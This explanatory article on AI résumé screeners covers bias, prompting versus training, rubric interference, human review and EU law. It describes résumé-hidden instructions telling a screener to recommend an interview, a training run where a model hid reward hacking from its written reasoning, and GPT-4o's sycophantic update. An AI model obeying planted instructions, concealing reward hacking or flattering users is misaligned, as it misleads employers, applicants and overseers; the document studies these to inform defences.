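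Results outside hiring are also mixed. In models that read images, *GGSS* (2026) found that an instruction to ignore race, ethnicity and gender worked inconsistently and sometimes increased bias, while a form of activation editing reduced bias in every model. In models that recommend products or content, *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) found that editing cut a measure of bias in the activations by a factor of three to eight, but the recommendations did not become fairer along with it, and in some models they became less fair. In those models, a better prompt made the recommendations modestly fairer. A paired test of the output is therefore still necessary even when editing has reduced the trace of gender inside the model.

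Editing also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a commercial model over the internet usually don't have. Their practical options are instructions, removing details and picking another model.

### Newer models and the cases where instructions help

The choice of model can matter as much as the instruction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* ran its paired test on 14 models without any instruction against bias. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had gaps of about 0.1 points for both race and gender.

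That is a good result for a model with no special instruction, but the test was easy in some respects. The prompt named the employer and location but left out the company's culture and any limit on the number of interviews, which are the details that produced gaps in earlier models. Each answer was also a single yes or no, which can hide a weak preference. The test ends with models from April 2026, and it doesn't show whether gaps stay small under harder conditions in the stronger models released since then.

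A prompt can also tell the model to act as a fair-minded expert. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries, either as an ordinary recruiter without training against bias or as a senior expert with fairness training and a standard method. In both roles, every model gave the male version of a résumé the higher average estimate, by 1% to 2.8%. Switching from the recruiter role to the expert role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

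Part of that gap came from descriptive wording that differed between the male and female versions. When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the expert. The expert role may have weakened their effect, but the two roles also differed in experience and method, so the fairness training may not be the reason.

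Instructions have worked best when the case is short, the irrelevant feature is explicit and the instruction specifies what to disregard, as in the scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues. They also helped in a 2024 experiment by Glazko and colleagues, cited by Keita and colleagues, in which a version of GPT-4 customised with principles of inclusion showed less bias against résumés that mentioned disability-related awards.

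An employer can look for similar gains by testing several wordings on the same pairs, with the real job description, company text and interview limit in place. Mistral's results suggest that this can help, since one wording left a gap less than a third as large as the others did. But the same wording left Gemini with a gap of 10.8 points, so the employer has to repeat the test after changing the model or the text around the instruction.

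## Changing the model by training

If no prompt wording fixes a fault in a screener, fine-tuning can change the model's weights instead. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired verdict more likely.

A miniature screener shows how this works. It considers only whether an applicant knows SQL, with a weight of 1, and whether there is a gap in employment, with a weight of −1. The log-odds of a yes are the sum of the weights for the facts that apply. An applicant with both SQL and a gap has log-odds of 0, which is a 50% chance of a yes. Suppose the employer did hire such an applicant. The standard training step is

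$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - p)\,x,$$

where x lists the facts (1 if present, 0 if not), y is 1 for a desired yes, p is the probability the model gave to yes, and η is the step size. With η = 1, the weights become 1.5 and −0.5. An applicant with SQL and no gap now has an 82% chance instead of 73%, and one with a gap and no SQL has 38% instead of 27%.

The change applies to every later résumé, even if the prompt doesn't mention gaps. But the employer may have cared only about SQL. Both weights moved because a single case can't show whether one fact mattered or both. Separating the two takes more cases, as it does with worked examples in a prompt.

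In theory, training can also produce behaviour that prompts can't, as it did with the mixture of two coins. Whether it works better than prompting in practice depends on the task.

### Judging several criteria at once

An operator with a ten-criterion rubric can send a separate request for each criterion or ask for all ten verdicts in one request. A single request is cheaper, but the verdict on one criterion can then depend on which others are in the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and measures it on medical conversations, answers to research questions and general instructions.

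The main measure is exact match, the share of samples on which every criterion gets the same verdict whether the criteria are judged one at a time or together. For Qwen3-32B on the medical samples, it was 36%. Randomness can't explain this, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a request with different random seeds.

The interference affects fewer verdicts than the figure suggests. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of individual criteria, so roughly one verdict in nine changed, and the changes were spread over many samples. If the disagreements fell independently, all the verdicts on a sample with nine criteria would match about 34% of the time. Shuffling the criteria also changed verdicts. On the research questions, Qwen3-14B gave fully consistent verdicts on only 26% of samples when the order varied.

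The study's remedy is *self-distillation*. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher" model. Here the teacher is a copy of the student that sees an easier version of the task:

1. The student judges all the criteria together, writing an analysis and a verdict for each.
2. A program cuts this text into one segment per criterion.
3. The teacher receives each segment with only its own criterion in the prompt, and computes a probability for every next token.
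4. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities, computed with all the criteria in view, move closer to the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights then move a thousandth of the way towards the student's, which keeps the target steady.

The quantity that training reduces is

$$L = L_{\text{analysis}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{structure}}.$$

The first term is the average difference between student and teacher on the analysis tokens. The second term covers the verdicts and the layout, where the teacher sees all the criteria, as the student does, so it only keeps the student from drifting. The method therefore corrects the analysis and relies on the verdict to change accordingly.

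In one example, Qwen3-14B scored an answer about business ethics on whether evidence supported it. When this was the only criterion, the model wrote that the concept was accurate but uncited and gave 3 out of 5. When two other criteria were added, it wrote that there was no factual evidence and gave 2. After training, it gave 3 with all three criteria present.

The table shows exact match before and after training.

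| Judge | Medical | Research questions | General instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |

Qwen3-32B didn't improve on the medical samples. The study's explanation is that the model was already fairly consistent there and that yes-or-no verdicts give a weaker training signal than graded scores. The medical test set also had only 50 samples (a tenth of 500), so 36% means 18 samples, and a modest gain or loss could easily go unnoticed.

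Making a model's verdicts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of medical verdicts when it judged the criteria together and 72.9% when it judged them one at a time. Training moved the joint verdicts closer to the single ones, and the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73.1%. Seeing the other criteria may have been helping this model. For the other three judges, the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 rose by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. GPT-4.1 is also a model, so these figures don't measure whether a doctor would agree.

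The best evidence that training changed how the model judges comes from criteria it hadn't trained on. After training only on research questions, Qwen3-14B gave the same verdict both ways on 82% of the criteria for general instructions, up from 72%. In ten samples, the average share of attention going from one criterion's analysis to another's also fell, from 3.9% to 1.4%. Petrov and colleagues argue that a prefix can't directly produce this kind of shift between parts of a text within a single attention layer.

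An operator who can't train the model can still avoid interference by sending each criterion in a separate request. The study doesn't compare its method with a reworded prompt, so it's unclear how much an instruction to judge each criterion independently would have helped.

### Five examples against eighteen thousand

In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and training on one task. They split published reports of unusual medical cases into stages and asked models what came next, such as a test, a treatment or a finding. A DeepSeek model marked an answer correct if it was clinically equivalent to what the report recorded.

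They trained three open models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce written reasoning and answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers to each question, DeepSeek scored them, and training made the above-average answers more likely. Each score combined four marks of 0, 1 or 2:

$$R = \frac{3\,s_{\text{correct}} + s_{\text{specific}} + 2\,s_{\text{grounded}} + s_{\text{complete}}}{14}.$$

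An answer that is fully correct and fully grounded in the case, but only partly specific and complete, gets (6 + 1 + 4 + 1)/14, or about 0.86.

| Model | No examples | Five examples in the prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.2% | 51.1% | 59.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 42.4% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-3-8B | 37.8% | 39.8% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
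| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9% | 60.4% | – | – |

Both kinds of training helped all three open models, while putting five examples in the prompt helped only HuatuoGPT and made both Qwen models worse. The trained models in the table had no examples in their prompts. When Ben Shoham and colleagues added five, the best trained model's score fell from 66.7% to 59.9%.

This was a weak form of prompting, however. The examples showed answers without the reasoning behind them, which probably encouraged models that normally reason at length to answer too quickly. Ben Shoham and colleagues therefore call the result a floor on what prompting can achieve. Training also used 18,581 decision points, while the prompt held only five. The comparison fairly reflects what an operator might do, but it doesn't show that training on the same five examples would work better than putting them in a prompt.

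The scores also depend on the judge. DeepSeek supplied both the training reward and the final marks, so a model could have gained by learning DeepSeek's preferences. When GPT-5.6 marked the best model's 500 answers instead, the score fell from 67.2% to 58.0%. Ben Shoham and colleagues didn't have GPT-5.6 mark the untrained models, so it's unclear how much of the 11-point gain from reinforcement learning would remain with a different judge.

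The models may also have learned patterns specific to case reports. One prediction, an MRI scan for a mass on the knee, was counted as wrong because the report recorded X-rays and an ultrasound first and the MRI later. An employer's whole purpose in training a model can be to teach it the patterns in the employer's records, because its standard may not exist anywhere else. Training also copies bad patterns. In 2018, Reuters reported that an Amazon résumé-ranking model had learned from past hiring to mark down résumés containing the word "women's".

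### A dedicated hiring model, tested by its maker

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* is the most direct comparison in hiring. It tests nine general models against Match Score, a model the company Eightfold trained on hiring data. Eightfold employs all four authors and supplied the test data, about 10,000 pairs of applicants and jobs with names and other personal details removed. The general models received a fixed prompt, the one whose ban on judging by protected attributes is in capital letters.

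The paper measures accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Match Score reached 0.85, and the best general models reached 0.77. On race, the lowest group's selection rate was 95.7% of the highest group's for Match Score and at most 80.9% for the general models. GPT-4o did better than Match Score on gender, with almost equal selection rates for men and women (a ratio of 0.997, against 0.933 for Match Score).

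"Successful" here means that the applicant reached a stage such as an interview or an offer. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when making those choices, the outcomes would partly reflect the ratings, and the accuracy figure would overstate how well the product predicts success. The ratios don't come from paired tests. Applicants from different groups had different résumés, and the models never saw their names, so a gap in selection rates could come from qualifications, indirect clues or both.

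The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training. Match Score isn't a further-trained version of one of the general models, and the paper didn't try worked examples or fine-tuning on those models. It shows that a specialised product beat general models given one prompt, on data from the product's maker.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

An applicant can hide an instruction in a résumé for the model to ignore the criteria and recommend an interview. The operator can warn the model about this in the system prompt, but the network receives both the warning and the hidden instruction as tokens. Only training can give the model a lasting tendency to favour one over the other.

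In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed such training in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked the developer's system prompt above the user's messages, and those above text from outside sources such as web pages. They trained GPT-3.5 to answer as if it had never seen a lower-ranked instruction when that instruction conflicted with a higher one, and to follow both when they were compatible. The model became much better at resisting attacks, including kinds that the training hadn't covered, but it also refused some harmless requests.

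Tests in 2025 found that models still didn't follow the ranking reliably. In *IHEval*, the best open model resolved only 48% of conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion* tested simple formatting conflicts and found that putting an instruction in the system prompt didn't reliably make models follow it over a conflicting one. In 2026, OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts simple enough for a short program to check, so that the model couldn't score well just by refusing. The model's average score on 16 tests of instruction priority rose from about 84% to 94%.

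That helps against hidden instructions, though a pool of thousands of applicants gives attackers many attempts at the remaining 6%. The training does much less for fairness. A surname isn't an instruction, so nothing in an ordinary résumé conflicts with "do not discriminate", and a model can give that sentence the highest priority and still score applicants differently based on their names. On regulation, *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) similarly argues that a system prompt is evidence of what a developer intends, and that only tests of the outputs show what the model does.

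### Writing a prompt's effect into the weights

Dherin and colleagues proved that an instruction acts on each token like a small change to the weights, but the change differs from one token to the next. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for one fixed change that comes close to all of them. For each of n examples, let $a_i$ be the output of attention without the instruction and $d_i$ the shift that the instruction causes. The matrix that fits best, in the sense of least squares, is

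$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_i W d_i a_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{\mathsf T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

In the earlier example with W = (2, 1), the first résumé needed the patch (1, 0) and the second needed (0, 2). The formula gives the single patch (1, 2), which reproduces the instruction's effect on both. That patch can still fail on a third résumé. If a = (1, 1) and d = (0, 1), the instruction would raise the output from 3 to 4, but the patch raises it to 6.

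Mazzawi and colleagues applied the method layer by layer to a Gemma 3 model with one billion weights, then deleted the instruction. With ten examples, the patched model added and multiplied numbers as accurately as the original model did with the instruction. A patch for rewriting toxic comments cut the toxicity rate from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the prompt, but the rewritten comments were less similar to the reference versions. Accuracy at naming capitals was 79.0% with the prompt and 47.6% with the patch.

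In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four frontier models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, edit the weights of a small Qwen model. The editors received 16 examples of a task, such as giving antonyms or translating words. They could run the small model up to 50 times and overwrite any weight, but could not use ordinary training. Without examples or edits, the small model got almost nothing right. With the 16 examples in its prompt, it averaged 89.3%, and LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples reached 87.9%. The edited model averaged between 88.5% and 93.0%, depending on the editor.

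The editors had an advantage because they knew the tasks and made up further examples. When Skianis and Likas restricted three editors to the 16 examples given, those editors reached 80% to 86%. In most runs, the editors measured the shift in activations that the examples caused, essentially a function vector, and wrote it into the weights. The same change in behaviour can therefore come from the prompt or from the weights.

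Rewording the queries widens the gap between putting examples in the prompt and changing the model. Skianis and Likas rewrote the queries in a question-and-answer layout that the editors hadn't seen. Accuracy was still 89% with examples in the prompt, but fell to 48% for a small update made by ordinary training and 13% for the edits by Claude Fable 5.1. Those edits had tied the new behaviour to the exact layout of the original queries. When the editors were told they would be scored on four wordings, their average accuracy across the four rose from 32% to 78%, still below the 88% for examples in the prompt.

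Training changes the weights used for every later input, but the change may have an effect only when the input resembles the training cases. An employer who fine-tunes a screener should include several application form layouts in the training data and test the screener again before introducing a new form.

### When training changes only the written reasoning

Training can also make a model look better while its behaviour stays the same or gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in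 the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures measure different things, but a rough calculation can relate them. If there were 100 hacks at the start, the 26% rise would make 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

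In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty was the cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

An employer could make the same mistake by fine-tuning a screener on rationales and penalising every mention of nationality. The rationales would probably stop mentioning it, whether or not it still affected the verdicts. Training on the verdicts, with matched pairs of applicants who should get the same answer, at least targets the screener's decisions, but the screener still needs to be tested on names and résumés that the training didn't include.

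### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI has changed both a model's prompt and its weights within two days to address the same fault. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

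By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. It didn't treat this change as sufficient, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Accounts of the cause differ. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an early message from OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed a system message with unintended effects and said the company had found an "antidote". The old system prompt did tell the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI later attributed the problem to training. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

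Both explanations could be partly right, since a prompt that was harmless with the old weights might have made the new ones worse. Separating them would require running the old and new weights, each with the old and new prompts, on the same conversations. In its account, OpenAI reports no such test and doesn't say how much the Sunday prompt change achieved by itself. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts.

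The fault also came from training, and OpenAI's checks failed to detect it. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. Employers who rent a model over the internet are exposed to this kind of change whenever the provider replaces the weights under the same product name. Their prompt stays the same, but their earlier test results no longer describe the model screening the résumés.

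## Human review: trials with reviewers and what the law requires

OpenAI released its sycophantic update even though some expert testers had sensed that something was off. People can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, but this helps only if they can change the result.

A reviewer with that power can add information and accountability that neither a prompt nor training supplies. The model has only the information about an applicant that is in the prompt. A recruiter can phone to ask whether five years of "data work" involved SQL, or may know that a particular college course covers it. A model with search tools could find some of these facts too. But a named employee can also answer for a rejection in court, which a model can't, and the applicant can ask that employee to look again. Accountability and appeal are worth having even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the model.

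Employers usually also expect reviewers to catch the model's mistakes, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### A trial with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen résumés with recommendations from a simulated AI system whose racial preferences the researchers controlled. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, then chose three people to interview. Of the four qualified candidates, two were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate had worked in a different occupation.

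Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, and Wilson and colleagues recorded which group got two. Participants first chose without recommendations. They then did three more rounds in random order, with balanced, moderately biased and completely one-sided recommendations. The researchers set the moderate bias by measuring how three real models ranked such résumés.

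The table gives the estimated probability that White candidates got two of the three places.

| AI recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| About three-quarters White | 75% | 70% |
| About three-quarters non-White | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Switching from only non-White to only White recommendations moved the participants' choices by 81 percentage points for high-paid jobs and 71 for low-paid ones. If the participants had ignored the recommendations, both figures would have been about zero. When the recommendations were moderately biased, the participants' choices did not differ significantly from them.

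The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants who followed the recommendation never had to pass over a clearly better person. The trial therefore doesn't show that people would accept an obvious mistake, but it does show that case-by-case review is a poor way to catch bias. A recruiter who sees one list with two White applicants recommended and two other applicants not recommended can't tell that the system always favors the White applicants. A paired test or a count over hundreds of cases would reveal the pattern.

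Participants who distrusted the system were still influenced by it. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were 45% less likely to favour White candidates for high-paid jobs when it recommended only non-White ones. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they screened résumés, and Wilson and colleagues report that this could raise the selection of candidates who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. The change also depended on the type of job, and the study reports no sign that the test made people follow the AI less.

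The participants were paid online volunteers, most with little or no hiring experience, and a language model had written the résumés. The researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate. Professional recruiters might do better. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain. Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias, so this experiment doesn't settle how recruiters behave in general.

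The balanced recommendations led to roughly even choices. In this setting, the reviewers followed the system's recommendations whether or not they were balanced, so making the model fairer would probably have helped more than adding another reviewer.

### Deferring too much and too little

Until 2023, most experiments on people working with AI used older systems such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of these experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If a person is right 80% of the time, a model 90% and the two together 86%, the person does better with the model's help, but the organisation would make fewer errors by using the model alone.

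The average includes both gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, combining the two tended to produce better results than either alone, but when the AI was better, combining them tended to make results worse. Decisions showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. An operator therefore needs to know whether its reviewers are better than the model at the cases they will see, and most operators have never measured this.

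In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. One group got recommendations without errors. For the other, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, so training and medical knowledge didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

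Reviewers can also give a good model too little weight, so overturning its verdict may introduce an error rather than correct one. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% with their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

### Whether a polished rationale helps the reviewer

A model's reasons give a reviewer more to check than a bare "reject" does, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong verdict more persuasive.

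Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, based a prompt on how lawyers and officers write. The prompt has the model state its conclusion, cite facts, defend the conclusion and restate it. Four open models with 12 to 14 billion weights answered yes-or-no questions in law, medicine and finance. They were right 83.9% of the time with this prompt, 78.6% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 80.9% with no explanation.

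Even with the best prompt, about one answer in six was wrong, and the wrong answers came with explanations as orderly as the rest. Qian and colleagues also scored the form of the explanations, giving credit for clear headings, numbers and phrases such as "based on". These scores correlated with correctness at between 0.20 and 0.42. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation, so a tidy explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right. The researchers argue that structure helps reviewers find errors, but warn that it may also make wrong answers more convincing. They did not test human reviewers, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

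In earlier experiments with people, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the problem themselves.

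An employer can use that condition to choose between rationales. A reviewer can check "No database work listed in any of the three jobs" in a minute by reading three entries in the résumé. "Limited technical breadth for a role of this seniority" sounds more thoughtful but contains nothing specific to verify. If the prompt asks for short quotations from the file, a program can also confirm that the quoted words are there. A reviewer still can't check an influence that the rationale omits, such as the applicant's surname.

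### How many errors review can correct

Suppose a model gives 10,000 verdicts, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers overturn 40% of the wrong verdicts they see, and the organisation can review 20% of all verdicts.

A random 20% contains about 100 of the errors, so reviewers correct 40. If the organisation can instead choose a 20% that contains 60% of the errors, reviewers see 300 and correct 120. In symbols, the number corrected is

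$$E \times s \times r,$$

where E is the number of errors, s is the share of them that reaches a reviewer, and r is the share of those that the reviewer overturns. Better selection triples the result here without any improvement in the reviewers. Doubling r to 80% with random selection would correct only 80.

This calculation leaves out the correct verdicts that reviewers overturn. The next table assumes that they overturn 2% of the correct verdicts they see.

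| Verdicts reviewed | Errors seen | Errors corrected | New errors | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Chosen 2,000 | 300 | 120 | 34 | 86 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 190 | 10 |

Reviewing everything takes five times as much work as reviewing the chosen cases and achieves far less. Right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a small rate of mistaken overturns would cancel most of the benefit. Cases that are harder for the model are probably harder for people too, so r may be lower in the chosen group. But it would have to fall from 40% to about 13% for reviewers to correct as few errors there as in the random sample.

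An organisation can *route by uncertainty*, sending a case to a person when the probabilities of yes and no are close, when repeated runs disagree, or when the verdict changes with the order of the evidence. This finds the cases most likely to be wrong only if the model's errors are concentrated among its uncertain verdicts. Some models used as judges make confident errors, and different models often share them. A bias can also push an applicant well below the cutoff, where the case looks clear.

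In hiring, mistaken rejections need more attention than mistaken acceptances. If an applicant wrongly passes a résumé screen, an interviewer may catch the mistake, but nobody meets an applicant who was wrongly rejected. An employer with few reviewers could therefore have them check more rejections than acceptances near the cutoff.

*Random audits* find few errors for the effort, as the table shows, but they can measure the error rate, including errors the model made with confidence. They need a better standard than the number of verdicts reviewers overturn. In the random sample above, reviewers would overturn 78 of 2,000 verdicts. Nearly half of those 78 were right, even though the overturn rate of 3.9% is close to the true error rate of 5%.

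For an audit, reviewers should therefore judge each case without knowing the model's verdict, and a second person should settle any disagreements. If this gives reliable answers, 200 cases are enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about three percentage points. Reviewers can then spend most of their time on selected cases. The organisation can also estimate r by mixing invented cases with known wrong verdicts into the reviewers' work, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. With 100 such cases, an observed rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

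Reviewers can also *judge before seeing the verdict* in ordinary work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested versions of this idea in *To Trust or to Think* by making people decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less. The trial by Wilson and colleagues gives indirect support, because participants showed little racial preference before they saw recommendations. It didn't test whether deciding first would have protected them from the influence of a later recommendation for the same case.

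Judging a case before seeing the model's verdict takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the whole file instead of skimming it for a reason to agree. Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and keep their own first answer when the model is right. A separate person or a written rule can decide what happens when the reviewer's and the model's answers differ. The reviewer should also not see the model's rationale before judging, because it would give the verdict away. Removing names from the file where they aren't needed also protects against the reviewer's own bias.

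An *appeal* can bring reviewers a case that no statistical rule would select, because applicants know facts about themselves that aren't in the file. Suppose 300 of the 500 errors are wrongful rejections, a tenth of those applicants appeal, and reviewers overturn 80% of the appealed verdicts after seeing the new evidence. Appeals then correct 24 errors. The other 270 people never complain, perhaps because they don't know that a model was involved or can't tell that the verdict was wrong. People with more time, confidence or legal advice are probably more likely to appeal, so the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the system's fairness. For appeals to be useful, the organisation has to tell applicants the model's decision and the facts it was based on, and give the reviewer authority to change it.

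### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many laws and policies rely on a human reviewer without requiring evidence that the reviewer can do the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Green argues that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies cause harm by letting agencies adopt flawed systems and point to the reviewer as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, the reviewer is blamed instead of the officials who chose the system or the company that built it.

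Green proposes replacing this with *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify involving one in the decision and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Green's proposal promising on the grounds that policy should account for people's tendency to take shortcuts.

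Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that reviewers are unreliable and tries to design oversight around that. He separates people who help make a decision from people who correct it afterwards, because the two need different support. He borrows principles such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons from democratic theory, which has long dealt with officials whom nobody should trust completely. On this view, the weakness of reviewers is a reason to build better institutions around them, which is fairly close to Green's own conclusion.

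Another reply is that reviewers have purposes besides catching errors. An applicant who appeals by supplying a missing certificate needs someone who can read it and change the verdict, even if that person would have missed the error in a routine check. This answers only part of Green's objection. It supports a right of appeal, but it doesn't justify using a bad screener on the grounds that somebody clicks "approve" on each rejection. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers who ran the Washington trial, reaches a conclusion like Green's and argues that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short.

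The most important evidence is how the particular reviewers perform, which can be tested by planting wrong verdicts among the cases they review. Reviewers are a safeguard if they overturn, say, 80% of the wrong verdicts and almost none of the right ones, but if they approve nearly everything, they mostly make the system look safer than it is.

### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the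 decision.

Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an employer can't add a token reviewer and claim that a decision is no longer "solely" automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar way around the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold these scores to lenders. One lender refused someone a loan after receiving their score. SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court left the German court to decide whether an exemption in national law applied, according to the law firm Michalsons.

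The ruling concerns a credit score that one company supplied to another, so it doesn't directly settle whether the same rule applies to an employer using its own language model. But its reasoning makes it risky to rely on a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the model. Recruiters who followed one-sided recommendations as closely as the participants in the Washington trial did would arguably be drawing strongly on them.

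Article 22 may change. The European Commission's original proposal to amend the GDPR and other laws, from November 2025, would have reworded it. These amendments are separate from the AI Digital Omnibus Regulation and were still awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. Article 14 requires these systems to allow human oversight while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary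 competence, training, authority and support.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act gives the provider, the company that supplies the system, too much of the responsibility for making reviewers aware of automation bias. Over-reliance also depends on how the organisation using the system arranges the work, such as how many cases a reviewer must clear in an hour. Awareness may not prevent over-reliance either, since even participants in the Washington trial who had a low opinion of the recommendations were influenced by them. Under Article 25, an organisation that turns a general AI system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. An employer could therefore become a provider unexpectedly by writing a prompt that makes a general chatbot screen applicants.

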